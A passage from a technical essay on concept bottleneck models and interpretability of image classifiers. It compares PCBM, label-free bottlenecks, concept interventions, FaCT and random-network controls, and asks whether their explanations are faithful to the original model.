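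A good reconstruction also guarantees that some head could recover the original's outputs from the concept scores. This property is concept sufficiency, which Kůr and colleagues call model completeness. It is a weak guarantee for PCBM, which trains its head on the true labels and so may learn a different one. The guarantee also doesn't show that the concept names are accurate. Random vectors that determine the activations allow perfect reconstruction, and therefore perfect fidelity, whatever names they are given.

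### Replace the original or explain it?

If the bottleneck model replaces the original, disagreement between the two matters little. The head weights are then part of the calculation behind every decision, and changes in the predictions may be welcome. For photographs of gulls in car parks, for example, a model that uses beaks would be preferable to one that relies on the background. A user who edits the model by pruning the concept "dog" from the class "table" also wants different predictions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues present PCBM mainly as a way to convert and edit models. For four of their six datasets, the "original" was a linear classifier that they trained for comparison, so there was no deployed model to explain.

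The original classifier often stays in use, or has already made the decisions that someone wants explained. A hospital that investigates a missed melanoma needs to know why the deployed classifier missed it. The bottleneck's weights could be misleading, because they might show a sensible reliance on blue-whitish veils while the deployed classifier relied on a ruler in the picture. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) write that a bottleneck trained on CLIP's labels interprets a specialist classifier through CLIP's measure of similarity. They consider this not fundamentally different from replacing the classifier with a CLIP-based model, and it can import CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to make mistakes when a picture contains writing.

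Treating the PCBM as a replacement for the original classifier is sound if the PCBM is actually deployed, but it doesn't justify claims about the original. When PCBM links "hair drier" to bathrooms, the weights show that the training data contain this pattern and that the new head uses it, but another classifier trained on the same data might not use it.

A concept list can also omit something the original classifier relies on. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for missing concepts that make the known ones seem contradictory. Suppose the known concepts are distances to the North and South Poles, measured parallel to the Earth's surface. Moving towards one pole normally means moving away from the other, but going deeper underground shortens both distances. Someone with no concept of depth can't make sense of both distances shrinking at once.

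One way to look for missing concepts is to compare the known concept vectors with directions from a sparse autoencoder, giving more weight to directions that change the black box's prediction. In 50 simulations, this measure was higher for a round Earth, where depth causes the contradiction, than for a flat one, where it doesn't. Ordinary angles between the vectors did not separate the two cases. A high value suggests that a concept is missing, but a person still has to work out what it is.

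### Training on the original's outputs

An obvious remedy is to train the bottleneck on the original's predictions instead of the true labels. Tapli and colleagues train their head this way, and Sammani and colleagues go further by using no class labels at all. They train a small network to map the activations to a vector $v$ in the space of a text encoder, a model that turns phrases into vectors. Each class $k$ has a vector $t_k$ for its name, and $v \cdot t_k$ is its new logit $z_k$. With $o_k$ for the original's probability, the loss is

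$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k o_k \log \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss is lowest when the new probabilities equal the original classifier's, including where the original is wrong or uncertain. The mapping reduced accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points across 40 ImageNet classifiers.

They then insert the concepts without further training. With $c_i$ for the text vector of concept $i$, the logit becomes

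$$z_k = \sum_i (v \cdot c_i)\,(c_i \cdot t_k)$$

The first factor is the concept score and the second is the head weight. With 20,000 common English words as concepts, excluding those too close to the class names, a ResNet-50 reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 76.1% originally.

As before, a small drop in accuracy doesn't rule out many disagreements between the bottleneck and the original classifier. A more serious problem is that the head weights come entirely from the text encoder. "Claws" has a high weight for "scorpion" if the encoder places the two phrases close together. With the same encoder and word list, all 40 classifiers would get identical weights.

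The concept scores depend on the classifier, but they may not reflect the features it uses. For example, a classifier might recognise scorpions by the sand around them. Training moves its representations of scorpion images towards the text vector for "scorpion", which could raise the score for "claws" even when no claws are visible. The explanation would then wrongly cite claws instead of sand, despite high fidelity.

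Training the bottleneck's head on the original classifier's outputs is the better way to explain that classifier, because the head at least learns to match the right predictions. Its fidelity still needs testing on images where cues conflict, such as gulls in car parks, because on ordinary photographs a head without the concept "sea" could use beaks to match a classifier that relies on the sea.

### Editing concepts inside the original

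Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave out the new head and let a user correct concepts in the original network. They train a probe $q$ to predict concepts from the activations, using a small labelled set. When a user supplies corrected values $c'$, they search for activations that match those values and stay close to the real ones:

$$a' = \arg\min_{\tilde a} \; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}\big(q(\tilde a), c'\big) + d(a, \tilde a)$$

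Here $d$ is the distance between the two sets of activations and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the correction counts. The original's remaining layers then compute a new prediction from $a'$. Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average fall in the classification loss after such corrections:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(a), y) - \mathcal{L}(F(a'), y)\big]$$

Correcting concepts improved an unmodified network's predictions on photographs of animals with 85 attributes, but not on chest X-rays. The X-ray result is surprising because the task was to decide whether an X-ray showed any finding, and most of the concepts were individual findings. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not have relied on these concepts much. But the probe also detected them poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.743, so the edits may have changed something other than the intended concepts.

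Post-hoc CBMs did no better on the X-rays, where corrections helped slightly, had no effect or did harm. In a simulation with an incomplete concept list, corrections made the post-hoc CBM worse but still improved the unmodified network.

Laguna and colleagues also fine-tune the layers above the edit to increase intervenability. Corrections then helped on X-rays too, and more than they helped an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The method is faithful to the original architecture and representations, as they claim, because the backbone stays the same, but fine-tuning changes the decision rule. Even without corrections, AUROC on X-rays rose from 0.789 to 0.808. The fine-tuned network is a useful replacement, but its response to an edit is no longer evidence about the deployed network.

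### Building concepts into the computation

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid a separate explanatory model by making the concepts a step in the classifier's own calculation. They insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers and pass only the rebuilt activations upwards. The other layers are of a special kind called B-cos. With $\hat w$ for a unit's weights, scaled to length 1, and $x$ for its input, the unit computes

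$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x, \hat w)\rvert^{B-1}$$

where $B$ is a fixed number above 1. The cosine factor favours inputs that align with the weights. Once it has been computed for an image, the whole unit is just a weighted sum of its inputs, and so is a stack of such units. Each logit therefore equals the sum of its concept contributions. The autoencoder's encoder has no constant terms, so each concept's activation is also an exact sum of pixel contributions.

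Adding autoencoders to B-cos networks reduced their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then deleted concepts in order of their contributions. The logit and accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by other importance measures, especially in earlier layers. In one layer, much of the fall came from a few concepts that contributed to every decision, but ranking by contribution still produced a faster fall when the researchers protected those concepts from deletion.

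Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't give the effect of removing a concept, because the effective weights depend on the input. For example, a B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.949 between its weights and input, so its output is 0.949 × 3 = 2.85. The second input's contribution is 0, but removing it would raise the output to 3.

FaCT is a better model for the replacement view because it has no unnamed bypass or separately trained head between the concepts and the decision. It can't explain a standard classifier already in use, because it needs a B-cos network and adding the autoencoder changes the predictions. Its concepts also start without names, so naming them raises the same questions as naming other discovered concepts.

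### Is the concept used or only readable?

An accurate probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations. To show that the original classifier uses the concept, one has to change it in the activations and run the classifier's remaining layers. Setting a weight to zero in a PCBM's head tests only that new head.

A basic test removes the concept's direction from the activations and measures how much the logit falls. Any large change to the activations may disturb the output, so the test also needs to measure the fall after removing random directions, with the activations changed by the same amount. The concept vector also has to be accurate. If it partly points toward another feature, moving the activations along it can change the logit even if the concept has no effect, as in the earlier colour example.

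Pairs of images that differ only in the concept provide a stronger test. If painting out a zebra's stripes lowers the zebra logit, the network uses something that the edit changed. The edited image can then be run again with the activations along the "stripes" vector held at their value from the unedited image. If the logit recovers, the effect passes through that direction. If it stays low, the network responds to the change through activations that the vector doesn't capture.

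An unchanged output is also ambiguous, because the classifier may still use the removed concept. Suppose the zebra output is the larger of a stripes score and a mane score, and both are 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and describes it as widespread in neural networks, where other pathways can compensate for a deleted part. Tests therefore need to remove concepts that might substitute for one another both individually and together.

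### Explanations of random networks

The "dead salmon" in that paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found apparently significant brain activity because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper warns of similar false findings about neural networks. Earlier studies found that heatmaps can remain plausible after a network's weights are randomised, that probes can recover information from random representations, and that sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable units in untrained transformers.

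The paper's demonstration uses a language model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's internal features correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations are no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The probe's success is harder to correct for, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a classifier trained on the scrambled input can still find useful patterns.

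The proposed remedy is to repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights and count only the difference between the two results as a finding. For probes, this control removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Other controls randomise only some layers or use a partly trained network.

For concept vectors, this control complements the one in TCAV, which compares a concept with random pictures but keeps the trained network. Suppose a linear classifier separates striped from unstriped pictures with 90% accuracy using features from a trained backbone and 80% using features from a random one. Training then adds only 10 points. Even a large difference would show only that training made stripes easier to detect in the backbone's features, so the edits are still needed to show that the original classifier uses stripes.
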